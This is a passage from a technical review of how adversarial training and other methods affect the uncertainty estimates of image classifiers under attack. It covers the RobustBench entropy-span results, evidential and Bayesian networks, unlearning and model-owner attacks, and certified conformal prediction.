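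A larger problem is that most classifiers have more than two classes. With two, a top probability of 0.82 fixes the entropy at 0.47. With 1,000, the entropy could be anywhere from 0.47 to 1.71, depending on how the model divides the other 0.18. If the top class has 0.4 and the other 999 share the rest evenly, the entropy is about 4.8, out of a maximum of 6.9. The label is still far from changing, because each of the other classes has a probability of only 0.0006. Resistance to label changes therefore limits entropy far less than it does with two classes. A label can also be close to changing when entropy is low. If two classes have 0.5 each and the other 998 have zero, the entropy is only 0.69.

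The reasoning about the bottom of the entropy range is also incomplete, because an image that starts with higher entropy is further from any fixed low value but can also fall further. An attack can lower an image's entropy by at most 0.1 if it starts at 0.1, but by up to 1.8 if it starts at 1.8. Ledda and colleagues themselves note that resistance to label changes gives no reason to expect resistance to over-confidence attacks.

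The training loss offers a more direct explanation for the top of the range. Adversarial training raises the lowest probability that the correct class can have within the budget. If that lowest value is p, and p is at least 1/K, then no perturbation within the budget can push the entropy above

−p · ln p − (1 − p) · ln(1 − p) + (1 − p) · ln(K − 1)

For p = 0.72, this cap is 0.59 with two classes, 1.21 with ten and 2.53 with 1,000. Unlike a ban on label changes, it stays well below the maximum entropy when there are many classes. The cap only helps on images where the training has worked, and it doesn't stop the entropy from falling.

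### What the 23 classifiers did under attack

Fifteen of the models were trained on CIFAR-10 and eight on ImageNet. Ledda and colleagues attacked 8,000 test images from each dataset, using the same budgets as RobustBench: 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. Each attack ran for 150 steps, by which time the losses had stopped improving.

The table shows ten of the models under their RobustBench labels. The last column is the mean span divided by the highest possible entropy, which is ln 10 ≈ 2.30 for CIFAR-10 and ln 1000 ≈ 6.91 for ImageNet.

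| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Mean span | Share of maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10** | | | | |
| Kang2021 (unreliable) | 93.7% | 64.2% | 0.149 | 6% |
| Addepalli2022, ResNet-18 | 85.7% | 52.5% | 0.335 | 15% |
| Cui2023 | 92.2% | 67.7% | 0.347 | 15% |
| Peng2023 | 93.3% | 71.1% | 0.368 | 16% |
| Engstrom2019, ResNet-50 | 87.0% | 49.3% | 0.821 | 36% |
| Xu2023 | 93.7% | 63.9% | 0.920 | 40% |
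| **ImageNet** | | | | |
| Liu2023, ConvNeXt-L | 78.0% | 58.5% | 1.348 | 20% |
| Liu2023, Swin-L | 78.9% | 59.6% | 1.797 | 26% |
| Salman2020, ResNet-18 | 52.9% | 25.3% | 1.850 | 27% |
| Engstrom2019, ResNet-50 | 62.6% | 29.2% | 2.272 | 33% |

Excluding Kang2021, the mean spans range from 0.335 to 0.920 on CIFAR-10 and from 1.348 to 2.272 on ImageNet. The ImageNet models do much worse in absolute terms, but the maximum entropy there is three times as large. As shares of the maximum, the spans are 15–40 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 20–33 per cent on ImageNet. Even these shares are not directly comparable, because the attacker had half the budget per pixel value on ImageNet.

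Kang2021's very small span is probably misleading. The network is a neural ODE, which computes its output by solving a differential equation. Such networks tend to have obfuscated gradients, which give an attacker little useful direction, so a gradient-based attack can miss harmful perturbations. RobustBench got its best estimate of this model's robust accuracy from perturbations crafted on another model. Ledda and colleagues used only gradient-based attacks and mark their Kang2021 result as unreliable.

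Protection varies widely between images, which the averages don't show. In four of the CIFAR-10 models, including Engstrom2019, most clean images had an entropy near 0.1. The under-confidence attack left one group of these images near 0.1 and raised another to about 1.6, so some images were well protected and others hardly at all. In three of the ImageNet models, the same attack moved many images to an entropy of about 5.2, three quarters of the maximum. The two-class argument gives no reason to expect protection from such increases.

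Resistance to label changes does not appear to be the main cause of a small span, because the models with the highest robust accuracy don't consistently have the smallest spans. Ledda and colleagues describe the link as slight. Their figures give a rank correlation between high robust accuracy and a small span of 0.44 across the 14 reliable CIFAR-10 models and 0.55 across the eight ImageNet models. With so few models, both correlations could be due to chance. On CIFAR-10, Addepalli2022 has one of the lowest robust accuracies and the smallest reliable span, while Xu2023 has a middling robust accuracy and the largest span.

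The paper also reports that transformers did better than the older ResNets on ImageNet. But its group of transformers includes two ConvNeXt networks, which are convolutional like the ResNets and had the smallest spans. The models also differ in size, extra training data and training method, so we can't tell from the leaderboard which of these made the difference.

### Confidence before and after the attacks

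ECE does not show whether a model is over-confident or under-confident, so Ledda and colleagues use a signed version, without the absolute value:

s-ECE = Σ (n(s)/N) · (accuracy(s) − confidence(s)), summing over all buckets s

A positive value means the model is under-confident on average, and a negative value means it is over-confident. The formula in both versions of the paper reverses the subtraction, but their tables and explanations follow the order shown here.

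Before any attack, 14 of the 15 CIFAR-10 models and seven of the eight ImageNet models were under-confident. After the over-confidence attack, only five CIFAR-10 models and four ImageNet models had become over-confident on average. Ledda and colleagues see this as natural robustness to over-confidence attacks.

However, the over-confidence attack changed the signed error more than the under-confidence attack did in 18 of the 23 models, though the difference was often only one or two hundredths. Many models stayed under-confident after the over-confidence attack because they had started out that way, even though the attack shifted their signed error. Lost accuracy may account for some of the difference between the attacks, since an under-confidence attack that changes labels lowers accuracy and confidence together, which limits the change in signed error. But the pattern also fits the training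 loss, which penalises only perturbations that lower the probability of the correct class.

Models with little under-confidence before the attack were easier to make overconfident. An ImageNet model labelled Wong2020 was almost perfectly calibrated before the attack, with a signed error of −0.01, but its error reached −0.28 after it. Its accuracy is about 56 per cent, so its average confidence under attack must have been about 84 per cent.

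### Unfamiliar images

Ledda and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could disguise unfamiliar images as familiar ones. They mixed 8,000 CIFAR-10 images with 800 outliers, which were either photographs from ten CIFAR-100 classes that the models had not seen or handwritten digits. They applied the over-confidence attack only to the outliers. (The caption of the results table labels it an under-confidence attack in both versions, which contradicts the description of the experiment.)

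Their main measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen outlier has higher entropy than a randomly chosen familiar image. A perfect estimate scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. A score below 0.5 means the outliers tend to look more familiar to the model than the real CIFAR-10 images do.

| Model | Unseen photographs, clean → 8/255 | Handwritten digits, clean → 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Gowal2021, WideResNet-70-16 | 0.830 → 0.676 | 0.777 → 0.745 |
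| Wang2023, WideResNet-70-16 | 0.836 → 0.674 | 0.651 → 0.589 |
| Wang2023, WideResNet-28-10 | 0.823 → 0.655 | 0.668 → 0.599 |
| Cui2023 | 0.816 → 0.651 | 0.602 → 0.541 |
| Rebuffi2021 | 0.818 → 0.642 | 0.724 → 0.635 |
| Xu2023 | 0.840 → 0.348 | 0.943 → 0.914 |

Five of the six models kept some ability to pick out the unseen photographs, which Ledda and colleagues contrast with the complete failure of undefended models. The exception was Xu2023, which had the highest AUROC of the six before the attack but fell from 0.840 to 0.348, worse than guessing. At half the attack budget, its AUROC was still 0.587. The paper also names Gowal2021 as especially sensitive, but its AUROC fell the least of the six.

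The results for digits show why a small span isn't enough. Cui2023 has one of the smallest spans in the study, yet it barely distinguished handwritten digits from animals or vehicles even without an attack. Xu2023 has the largest span, but it detected attacked digits as unfamiliar more reliably than any of the other five models detected unaltered ones. Ledda and colleagues point out that entropy mainly reflects ambiguity, whereas the problem with digits is that the model lacks knowledge of them. This may be why most of the models were worse at detecting digits than at detecting photographs that resemble their training data.

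### Under-confidence as a cost

A model that gives every class the same probability for every image has a span of zero, and its uncertainty estimate is useless. None of the 23 models is that extreme, but some spread probability too evenly across classes. Addepalli2022 labels about 86 per cent of clean images correctly, but its signed error of 0.39 implies an average confidence of about 47 per cent. For Cui2023, the figures are 92 and 60 per cent.

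Under-confident models also tend to have small spans. Across the 14 reliable CIFAR-10 models, the rank correlation between a high signed error on clean images and a small span is 0.84, almost twice the figure for robust accuracy. On ImageNet it is 0.57, about the same as for robust accuracy. The theory predicts this link, but it also predicts more under-confidence where β is larger, so the least robust models should be the most under-confident. On CIFAR-10, however, the model with the lowest robust accuracy, Engstrom2019, has a signed error of only 0.09, compared with 0.27 for Peng2023, which has the highest robust accuracy.

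A model can have a small span without being robust. In the last section's example, an attacker raised a scan's entropy from 0.39 to 1.09 by lowering its first raw score from 3.0 to 0.4. Suppose the hospital divides all raw scores by ten before applying softmax. The label stays the same, but the attack now raises the entropy only from 1.089 to 1.098, a change about 70 times smaller. The hospital is no safer, though. Its old review threshold would now send nearly every scan to a radiologist, so it would have to raise the threshold. If it chose 1.095, the attack would still send this scan to review.

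The span is therefore easier to interpret alongside the spread of entropies on clean images. In the CIFAR-10 models labelled Cui2023, Peng2023 and Wang2023, clean entropies lie fairly evenly between about 0.6 and 1.8. The models' mean spans of 0.35 to 0.38 are about 30 per cent of that interval, so an attacker could move a typical image past many others in the review queue, but not from one end to the other. In Engstrom2019, most clean images have an entropy near 0.1, and the mean span of 0.821 is larger than the average clean entropy of about 0.6.

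A hospital could correct under-confidence by multiplying all raw scores by a constant, but this would undo some of the protection. In the two-class example, adversarial training lowered the model's probability from 0.9 to 0.82 and the span from 0.50 to 0.31. Rescaling the scores to bring 0.82 back to 0.9 widens the attacker's range to 0.80–0.97 and the span to 0.38, which reverses about a third of the reduction in span.

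Researchers disagree about whether adversarial training necessarily makes a model under-confident. In 2024, Wu, Wang and Chen found that robust models tend to have smoother and well-calibrated outputs, and used this to design better training labels. In *Calibration Attacks*, ResNet-50 networks with ordinary adversarial training were about as well calibrated on clean images as undefended ones. Their ECE was 0.035 on CIFAR-100 (0.052 without the defence) and 0.017 on traffic signs (0.019 without it). The three RobustBench models in the same study had higher clean ECEs, between 0.137 and 0.190. The effect on calibration thus seems to depend on how a model was trained, and the models that rank highest for robust accuracy may be poorly calibrated.

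### The missing comparison with ordinary networks

All 23 classifiers on the leaderboard are defended, so it shows how robust models differ from each other but not how much adversarial training helped. A mean span of 0.368 would be a large improvement if an undefended network of the same design had a span of 2, but a small one if it had 0.5. The published version adds one undefended model, a segmentation network whose mean span was about ten times that of a robust network of a different design. For classifiers, the paper cites 2023 experiments by Ledda and colleagues, in which attacks made outliers look more familiar than the real test images. Those experiments used dropout networks, ensembles and a different mix of images, so they are not a matched comparison.

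The studies in the last section compared defended and undefended classifiers, with mixed results. Galil and El-Yaniv saw a benefit only against very small perturbations, while *Calibration Attacks* found a benefit for ResNet-50 on all three datasets. In the same paper, adversarial training lowered a vision transformer's ECE on CIFAR-100 after the maximum miscalibration attack only from 0.616 to 0.519, and its clean accuracy dropped from 93.5 to 88.6 per cent. For the same kind of transformer on Caltech-101, ECE after the attack fell from 0.415 to 0.229.

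Adversarial training can also do harm. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) compared an adversarially trained model with an undefended baseline and other defences. When the attack targeted entropy, the adversarially trained model did worse than its robustness to standard attacks would suggest, which the paper attributes to weaknesses in the model's calibration. When the models predicted a number instead of a class, adversarial training did worse than no defence under most attacks.

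Martínez-Martínez and colleagues tested under-confidence attacks on six network designs and seven datasets, including medical images. One attack splits the model's probability between two classes, and the other spreads it over all of them. They also used these attacks in training, in place of attacks on the label. On CIFAR-10, the models trained this way resisted every under-confidence attack better than ordinary adversarially trained models did, and training needed half as many gradient steps. *Calibration Attacks* had found the opposite for its own version of this idea, which trained on over-confident examples as well as under-confident ones. Training against attacks on confidence may therefore work better or worse than ordinary adversarial training, depending on the examples used.

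## Does that protection survive other measures of uncertainty and other attackers?

The uncertainty span measures how far an attacker can move a model's entropy. The hospital's review rule depends instead on how the scans rank by uncertainty, and wrong answers should rank as more uncertain than right ones.

### A narrow span and a bad order

Suppose two models each label eight of ten scans correctly, and the hospital accepts the eight scans with the lowest entropy.

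| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the eight right answers | 0.20 to 0.50 | 0.80 to 0.90 |
| Entropy of the two wrong answers | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| How far an attacker can move any entropy | 0.15 either way | 0.02 either way |
| Uncertainty span | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| Selective risk, whatever the attacker does | 0% | 25% |

With model A, the attacker can raise a right answer's uncertainty to at most 0.65 and lower a wrong answer's to at least 0.75, so the eight scans the hospital accepts always have right answers. Model B's span is less than a seventh of model A's, but its two wrong answers stay less uncertain than all its right ones, so two of the eight accepted scans have wrong answers. In *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, a doctoral thesis on models that decline to answer, Rabanser (2025) explains why calibration alone cannot fix such ranking errors.

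In *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026) looked for such errors in adversarially trained classifiers. They trained models with six existing methods, three times each, using the same data and networks. This removes many of the differences that make the RobustBench models hard to compare. They then attacked the models with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks that try to change the predicted label.

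Their main measure is the AUGRC, the area under the generalised risk-coverage curve. Unlike the selective risk, the generalised risk is a share of all images, namely those that the model both accepts and mislabels. The AUGRC averages it over every possible coverage. It depends on the error rate e and on the probability A that a random wrong answer has higher uncertainty than a random right one:

AUGRC = e²/2 + (1 − A) · e · (1 − e)

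The first term remains even if the order is perfect, and a bad order adds the second. The table shows four of the methods on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. The last column is calculated from the formula.

| Training method | Accuracy under attack | AUGRC, clean | AUGRC under attack | A under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 51.6% | 2.8% | 12.3% | 0.98 |
| TRADES | 52.9% | 3.8% | 12.8% | 0.93 |
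| TRADES-AWP | 55.9% | 3.6% | 11.3% | 0.94 |
| IKL-AT | 56.2% | 3.5% | 11.3% | 0.93 |

TRADES trains on clean images and adds a penalty if the prediction changes when an attacker perturbs the image. It is more accurate under attack than ordinary adversarial training, but its AUGRC is higher because it ranks its answers by uncertainty less well. The same happened with a second way of varying the training images. TRADES-AWP also perturbs the network's parameters during training, and IKL-AT measures the change in the prediction differently. Both also rank their answers less well, but they gain enough accuracy to outweigh this.

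Sournac and colleagues conclude that gains in robust accuracy do not reliably improve uncertainty. In one of their examples, IKL-AT has a higher accuracy than ordinary adversarial training (69.9 against 68.1 per cent) but also a higher, and therefore worse, AUGRC (8.0 against 7.9 per cent). These figures are averages of clean and attacked images over four ways of varying the training data. IKL-AT's AUGRC is higher only on clean images (4.2 against 3.2 per cent), and under attack it is lower (11.8 against 12.5 per cent).

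Absolute risk is high for all these methods. If a user tolerated a selective risk of 5 per cent under attack, TRADES-AWP could answer only 26 per cent of the images and IKL-AT only 23 per cent.

The values of A in the table are also inflated, because the standard AutoAttack returns the original image when it fails to change the label, so most right answers keep the confidence they had before the attack. Sournac and colleagues also ran 100 steps of projected gradient descent, which perturbs every image. This attack changes fewer labels, but in one of the four set-ups it raised the AUGRC of ordinary adversarial training from 12.2 to 15.5 per cent. By the formula, A must have fallen from 0.97 to 0.84 or less. Neither attack targets the uncertainty estimate, so an attacker who lowered confidence in right answers and raised it in wrong ones, as Galil and El-Yaniv did, could presumably do more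 damage.

### Evidence and ignorance

The RobustBench study measured only the entropy of single networks. Evidential deep learning gives a single network a way to express epistemic uncertainty too. For each of K classes, the network outputs an amount of evidence e(k), which is zero or more. These amounts define a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over sets of class probabilities:

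α(k) = e(k) + 1, S = Σ α(k), expected p(k) = α(k)/S, vacuity = K/S

Vacuity is the estimate of epistemic uncertainty. It is 1 when there is no evidence and falls as evidence for any class accumulates. With three classes and no evidence, every class has an expected probability of one third. With 99 units of evidence for each class, the probabilities and the entropy are the same, but the vacuity is 0.01. This corresponds to an input that resembles many training cases but is still ambiguous.

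Protecting the entropy may not protect the vacuity. Suppose a scan has α values of 18, 1 and 1, which give a probability of 0.9 for benign and a vacuity of 0.15. If an attacker multiplies all three values by ten, the entropy doesn't change, so the entropy span would be zero, but the vacuity falls to 0.015.

Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018) introduced the method in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* and reported that it handled adversarial perturbations better than earlier methods did. But in *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2020) tested several models of this family with attacks on the uncertainty itself, raising confidence on unfamiliar inputs and lowering it on familiar ones. With standard training, the models' uncertainty did not robustly indicate which answers were right or which inputs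 an attacker had altered.

Sournac and colleagues combined evidential learning with adversarial training. Their method searches for the perturbation that most changes the logarithms of the α values, then penalises that change while fitting the correct labels on clean images. If no logarithm moves by more than ρ, then S changes by a factor of at most e^ρ. With ρ = 0.1, a vacuity of 0.15 would stay between 0.136 and 0.166. A similar bound holds for each expected probability, so the method should in principle limit changes in both kinds of uncertainty. However, training only discourages large changes and does not guarantee a small ρ on a new image.

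In the set-up of the table above, evidential adversarial training had 55.4 per cent accuracy under attack and the lowest AUGRC of any method, 10.7 per cent. Much of this advantage disappeared in a stricter comparison, where all methods used entropy to reject images and faced the 100-step attack. Its AUGRC there was 13.1 per cent, against 13.4 per cent for TRADES-AWP, although the gap on clean images stayed larger. These tests rejected images by entropy and used attacks aimed at the label, so they do not show how far an attacker could change the vacuity.

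The inner search for changes in the evidence may be unnecessary. When Sournac and colleagues replaced it with an ordinary attack on the label, the average AUGRC fell slightly, from 6.7 to 6.4 per cent. Replacing the evidential loss on clean images with the usual loss raised it to 7.9 per cent. How the network learns to express evidence thus seems to matter more than the kind of perturbation it trains on.

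The evidential loss includes a penalty on evidence for the wrong classes. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) found that adversarial training of evidential models is sensitive to the strength of this penalty and can become ineffective. With ordinary training, a stronger penalty raised the vacuity of attacked images, as desired.

Barker, Bethell and Gerasimou (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Quantification via Conflict-Aware Evidential Deep Learning*, instead leave the trained network unchanged and check whether its evidence is consistent. They make several altered copies of each input that should all have the same label, and collect the α values for each copy. They then compute a conflict score C between 0 and 1, which rises if the evidence for a class varies between copies or if several classes have strong evidence at once. Finally, they average the α values over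 the copies and multiply them by exp(−δC), where δ sets the strength of the correction. With δ = 1 and C = 0.7, average values of 18, 1 and 1 would shrink by half. The probabilities would not change, but the vacuity would double from 0.15 to 0.30.

The preprint, *Quantifying Adversarial Uncertainty in Evidential Deep Learning using Conflict Resolution* (2025), reports the share of images that each model accepted:

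| Training data, unfamiliar data | Method | Familiar images accepted | Attacked images accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, clothing | Evidential learning | 96.6% | 52.2% |
| | With conflict correction | 94.2% | 15.5% |
| Handwritten digits, Japanese characters | Evidential learning | 95.4% | 20.9% |
| | With conflict correction | 92.4% | 3.0% |

On CIFAR-10, with photographed digits as the unfamiliar data, the share of attacked images that were accepted fell from 20.0 to 1.3 per cent. In the clothing experiment, most of the benefit came from averaging over the copies, which alone reduced the share from 52.2 to 16.4 per cent.

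The method resembles the dropout detector that Carlini and Wagner broke, because it also treats disagreement between several predictions as a warning. An attacker could search for a perturbation that makes the altered copies agree. Barker and colleagues prove that their score rises with conflict, but this does not stop an attacker from reducing the conflict. The results support adding a second check to an evidential model, but they don't show whether adversarial training would have protected its vacuity.

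### The dispute over Bayesian networks

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its parameters instead of one fixed set. To classify an image, it draws several sets of parameters, makes a prediction with each and averages the results. MC-dropout approximates this with less computation.

*Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* (Carbone and colleagues, 2020) argues that Bayesian neural networks resist attacks without adversarial training. It proves that, in the limit of large data, the gradients of the loss average to zero over the possible parameters. If making a pixel brighter raises the loss for half of the sampled networks and lowers it equally for the other half, the average gradient for that pixel is zero, so a gradient attack leaves it unchanged. In the paper's experiments, two popular gradient attacks failed against Bayesian networks.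 *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (Bortolussi and colleagues, 2022) extends the argument.

In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) found that programming errors in both papers' code had weakened the attacks. The code averaged the gradients of the sampled networks, whereas a stronger attack takes the gradient of the loss for the averaged prediction. Very large raw scores also caused numerical overflow, which set many gradients to zero. The code also applied softmax twice. With ten classes, a second softmax turns a probability of 1 into 0.23, so the loss hardly responds to changes in the image.

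The corrections reversed the result. The most accurate way to sample the parameters is Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which is practical only for small networks. For an HMC network classifying handwritten digits under a gradient attack, the correction lowered the reported accuracy from 97.0 to 2.2 per cent. For an approximation that needs less computation, it lowered accuracy from 93.8 to 0.1 per cent. Feng and colleagues argue that the proof describes a limit the tested networks do not reach, though they do not dispute the proof itself.

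Feng and colleagues also attacked the uncertainty estimates of networks they had trained themselves. Half the images in each test set were familiar and half unfamiliar, and the attacker altered only the unfamiliar ones, to make them look certain. As the model rejected more of the images it was most uncertain about, they measured its accuracy on the rest, counting every unfamiliar image as an error. This accuracy, averaged over all rejection rates, would be 87.5 per cent for a perfect detector, 50 per cent for a random one and 12.5 per cent for the worst possible one.

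| Familiar data | Method | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | HMC | 83.9% | 47.2% |
| Handwritten digits | MC-dropout | 83.9% | 20.0% |
| Handwritten digits | Function-space variational inference | 84.1% | 15.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | MC-dropout | 77.5% | 15.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Function-space variational inference | 80.5% | 15.2% |

Function-space variational inference was among the best approximate methods at the time, but the attack made it reject almost all the familiar images first. HMC did better, performing close to random rejection. In a separate test, where the attacker altered familiar images to get confident but wrong labels, HMC averaged 60 per cent on digits, which is better than chance. A more faithful Bayesian calculation may give some protection, but nobody can yet run HMC on networks as large as those in the RobustBench study.

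Feng and colleagues used total uncertainty, the entropy of the averaged prediction, because they found no advantage in the epistemic part alone. None of the tested networks had adversarial training. The experiments therefore show that Bayesian methods do not remove the need for adversarial training, but they do not show how well it would protect a Bayesian network's epistemic uncertainty.

### An attacker who deletes training data

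Adversarial training prepares a fixed model for altered inputs, but some attackers can change the model itself. Privacy laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation let people request the deletion of their data. Machine unlearning removes the influence of deleted examples from a trained model without retraining it from scratch.

Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unveiling Predictive Uncertainty Vulnerabilities*, showed how someone who has supplied training data could abuse the right to have it deleted. The attacker chooses which of their examples to delete so that the model's confidence on certain target images changes but its labels do not. Trying every combination would take too long, so the attacker calculates which parameter change would best produce the desired confidence, then chooses deletions that should push the parameters in that direction. A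 second term in the objective makes the new confidence values resemble those of ordinary images nearby, so that they attract less attention.

The main experiment lowered confidence on some targets and raised it on others. On CIFAR-10, the ECE of softmax confidence rose from 0.100 to 0.338, while deleting random examples left it unchanged. ECE rose from 0.115 to 0.287 for deep ensembles and from 0.117 to 0.313 for MC-dropout. It rose least for isotonic regression, which recalibrates a model's confidence after training, but still more than doubled, from 0.096 to 0.206.

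Qian and colleagues report that the attack remained effective against adversarially trained models. This is unsurprising, because a deletion request doesn't change the inputs. But the attacker needs considerable access. In the experiments, the examples available for deletion came from the training images closest to each target. A hospital could make the attack harder by checking calibration after each round of deletions, particularly on scans most similar to the deleted ones.

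### An owner who invents uncertainty

The attacker may also be the organisation that owns the model. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a lender that wants to avoid serving a certain group without openly rejecting its members. The lender trains its model to be uncertain about them and sends them all through a slow manual review, which looks like caution to a regulator.

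Their attack, called Mirage, uses the ordinary loss for most inputs. For inputs in the targeted group, it trains the model towards a nearly even distribution that still slightly favours the correct class y. With C classes and a small bias b, the target is

t(y) = b + (1 − b)/C, and t(k) = (1 − b)/C for every other class k

When a model predicts whether an applicant will repay a loan, b = 0.2 means that it gives the correct outcome a probability of 0.6 and the other outcome 0.4. If the lender reviews every prediction with a probability below 0.7, it will review every applicant in the group, even though the model usually predicts correctly whether they will repay.

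In one experiment, Mirage targeted people under 35 with a credit score below 600 who wanted a home improvement loan. It left overall accuracy at about 92 per cent and accuracy within the group at about 94 per cent, so an audit of accuracy would not have detected the manipulation. Rabanser and colleagues also prove that an owner can build a network that is identical to an unmanipulated one outside the chosen region but has altered scores inside it. Robustness to small input changes doesn't prevent this, because the owner doesn't need to change any inputs.

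Calibration does reveal the attack, because confidence in the targeted group is about 0.6 but accuracy is about 94 per cent. The proposed audit, Confidential Guardian, checks this gap on a reference dataset that the auditor chooses. The lender first commits cryptographically to one model. It then proves that this model produced the confidence scores and that the gap in every confidence bucket is below a set limit. It uses zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a calculation is correct without revealing the data behind it, so the auditor learns only whether the model passed.

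For the loan model, the proof took 0.42 seconds per person in the reference dataset. For a ResNet-50 that estimated age from photographs, it required 333 seconds and 1.27 gigabytes of communication per image. At that rate, an audit with 1,000 photographs would take almost four days.

The audit can miss an attack if the reference dataset contains too few people from the targeted group. The experiments may also overstate how easy a careful attack would be to detect. In one experiment, Mirage targeted willow trees, which made up 1 per cent of the images, and the ECE rose from 0.066 to 0.182. Changing the confidence of 1 per cent of images can change the ECE by at most 0.02, so most of the rise must have had another cause, perhaps fine-tuning that disturbed the confidence of other images. If an owner avoided this side effect, the overall ECE would rise less, though the gap in the targeted bucket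 could still be large.

Models that nobody has tampered with can also fail the audit. Rabanser and colleagues advise treating a failure as a reason to investigate, since miscalibration has many causes. Adversarial training can be one of them. Addepalli2022, for example, is under-confident enough that a calibration audit would flag it.

### What remains of the image result

The finding holds for an attacker who changes pixels within the budget and cannot alter the model or its training data. Against that attacker, adversarial training greatly reduces wrong labels, and there is moderate evidence that it also limits how far the attacker can move the entropy. Since an undefended network mislabels almost every image under a strong attack, the gain in accuracy alone lowers the selective risk considerably.

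The evidence does not show that users can rely on the uncertainty estimates of every robust model. Two models with similar robust accuracy can rank their answers differently by uncertainty, and the effect on epistemic uncertainty is largely untested. To show that the protection transfers to another kind of model, an experiment would need to attack the uncertainty estimate that the model's users rely on and check whether that estimate still separates right answers from wrong ones.

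## Can uncertainty under attack be guaranteed instead of tested?

An attack experiment can only show that an uncertainty estimate is at least as fragile as that attack revealed, because a better search might do more damage. A guarantee proves that no perturbation within the allowed size can do more than a stated amount of damage. The most developed guarantees build on conformal prediction, which replaces a model's single label with a set of labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability. The size of the set serves as an uncertainty estimate. For example, a hospital could accept the model's label when the set contains only one and send the other scans to a radiologist.

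### Building the set

The hospital first sets aside some labelled scans that the model did not train on, called the calibration set. For each scan it computes a score, commonly one minus the probability that the model gives to the correct label:

S(x, y) = 1 − p(y)

Suppose the scores of ten calibration scans, in order, are 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55 and 0.80. The hospital wants the set to contain the right label at least 80 per cent of the time, so it tolerates an error rate of α = 0.2. With n calibration scans, the threshold τ is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here that is 11 × 0.8 = 8.8, so the hospital takes the ninth score, 0.55. For a new scan, it computes the score of every possible label and keeps those that do not exceed the threshold:

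C(x) = {k : S(x, k) ≤ τ}

In this case, the set contains every label with a probability of at least 0.45.

The guarantee follows from an argument about ranks. If the new scan comes from the same source as the calibration scans, its true label's score is equally likely to take any of the 11 places in the combined order, so it has a 9/11 chance, or 82 per cent, of falling in the first nine. The formal condition is exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the scans is equally likely. The argument assumes nothing about the model, so a poor model produces larger sets, but they contain the right label just as often.

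An attacker breaks exchangeability by altering the new scan but not the calibration scans. This makes the new score more likely to rank near the top. Suppose a scan shows a malignant lesion, and the model gives probabilities of 0.48 for benign, 0.46 for malignant and 0.06 for no lesion. The set contains "benign" and "malignant", so a radiologist reviews the scan. An attacker then changes the probabilities to 0.64, 0.30 and 0.06. The model's top label is still "benign", but "malignant" now has a score of 0.70 and drops out of the set, so nobody reviews the scan.

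The defence is to raise the threshold. If an attacker can increase any score by at most M, a true label that scored at most τ before the attack scores at most τ + M after it. A prediction set with threshold τ + M therefore keeps at least the original coverage.

| Scan (benign, malignant, no lesion) | τ = 0.55 | M = 0.2, threshold 0.75 | M = 0.4, threshold 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malignant, before the attack (0.48, 0.46, 0.06) | benign, malignant | benign, malignant | all three |
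| The same scan, after the attack (0.64, 0.30, 0.06) | benign | benign, malignant | all three |
| Clear benign scan (0.84, 0.12, 0.04) | benign | benign | benign, malignant |

The extra caution also affects unaltered scans. One with probabilities of 0.64, 0.30 and 0.06 would go to review too, because the hospital cannot tell it from the attacked one.

The higher threshold also makes under-confidence attacks easier. With M = 0.2, an attacker can raise the clear scan's probability of "malignant" from 0.12 to 0.26. The robust set then includes "malignant" and the scan goes to review, although the ordinary set would still contain only "benign". Coverage guarantees do not limit the set's size, and *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes an attack that enlarges the set until it is uninformative.

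### Bounding the score with noise

Finding M for a real network is the difficult step. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) provided the most widely used tool. Randomised smoothing adds Gaussian noise to an input many times and combines the model's outputs. Two nearby inputs have almost the same distribution of noisy copies, so their average outputs must be similar, whatever the network.

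Gendler and colleagues combined this with conformal prediction in 2022. Their method averages the score over noise with standard deviation σ and converts the average with Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution:

S̃(x, y) = Φ⁻¹(average of S(x + noise, y))

A perturbation with ℓ2 norm ε (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes) can change S̃ by at most ε/σ, so the threshold on S̃ rises by that amount. With ε = 0.125 and σ = 0.25, a threshold of 0.55 on the average score becomes 0.73.

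Yan, Romano and Weng (2024), in *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency*, found that Gendler and colleagues had not accounted for estimation error in this guarantee. The method estimates the average from a few hundred noisy copies because nobody can compute it exactly. Accounting for the error would have been difficult because the threshold depends on every calibration image at once. If each of 10,000 estimates is within its error limit with a probability of 0.999, the probability that all of them are is about 0.00005.

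The correction treats the estimated average itself as the score. Calibration and test images go through the same random procedure, so their scores remain exchangeable. The error then matters only for the test image, before and after the attack, and a standard inequality limits it to

b = √(−ln β / 2N)

for N noisy copies and a failure probability of β. With N = 256 and β = 0.001, b is 0.12. Allowing for this error before and after the attack moves the example's threshold from 0.73 to 0.94, so the set would include any label with an average probability of at least 0.06.

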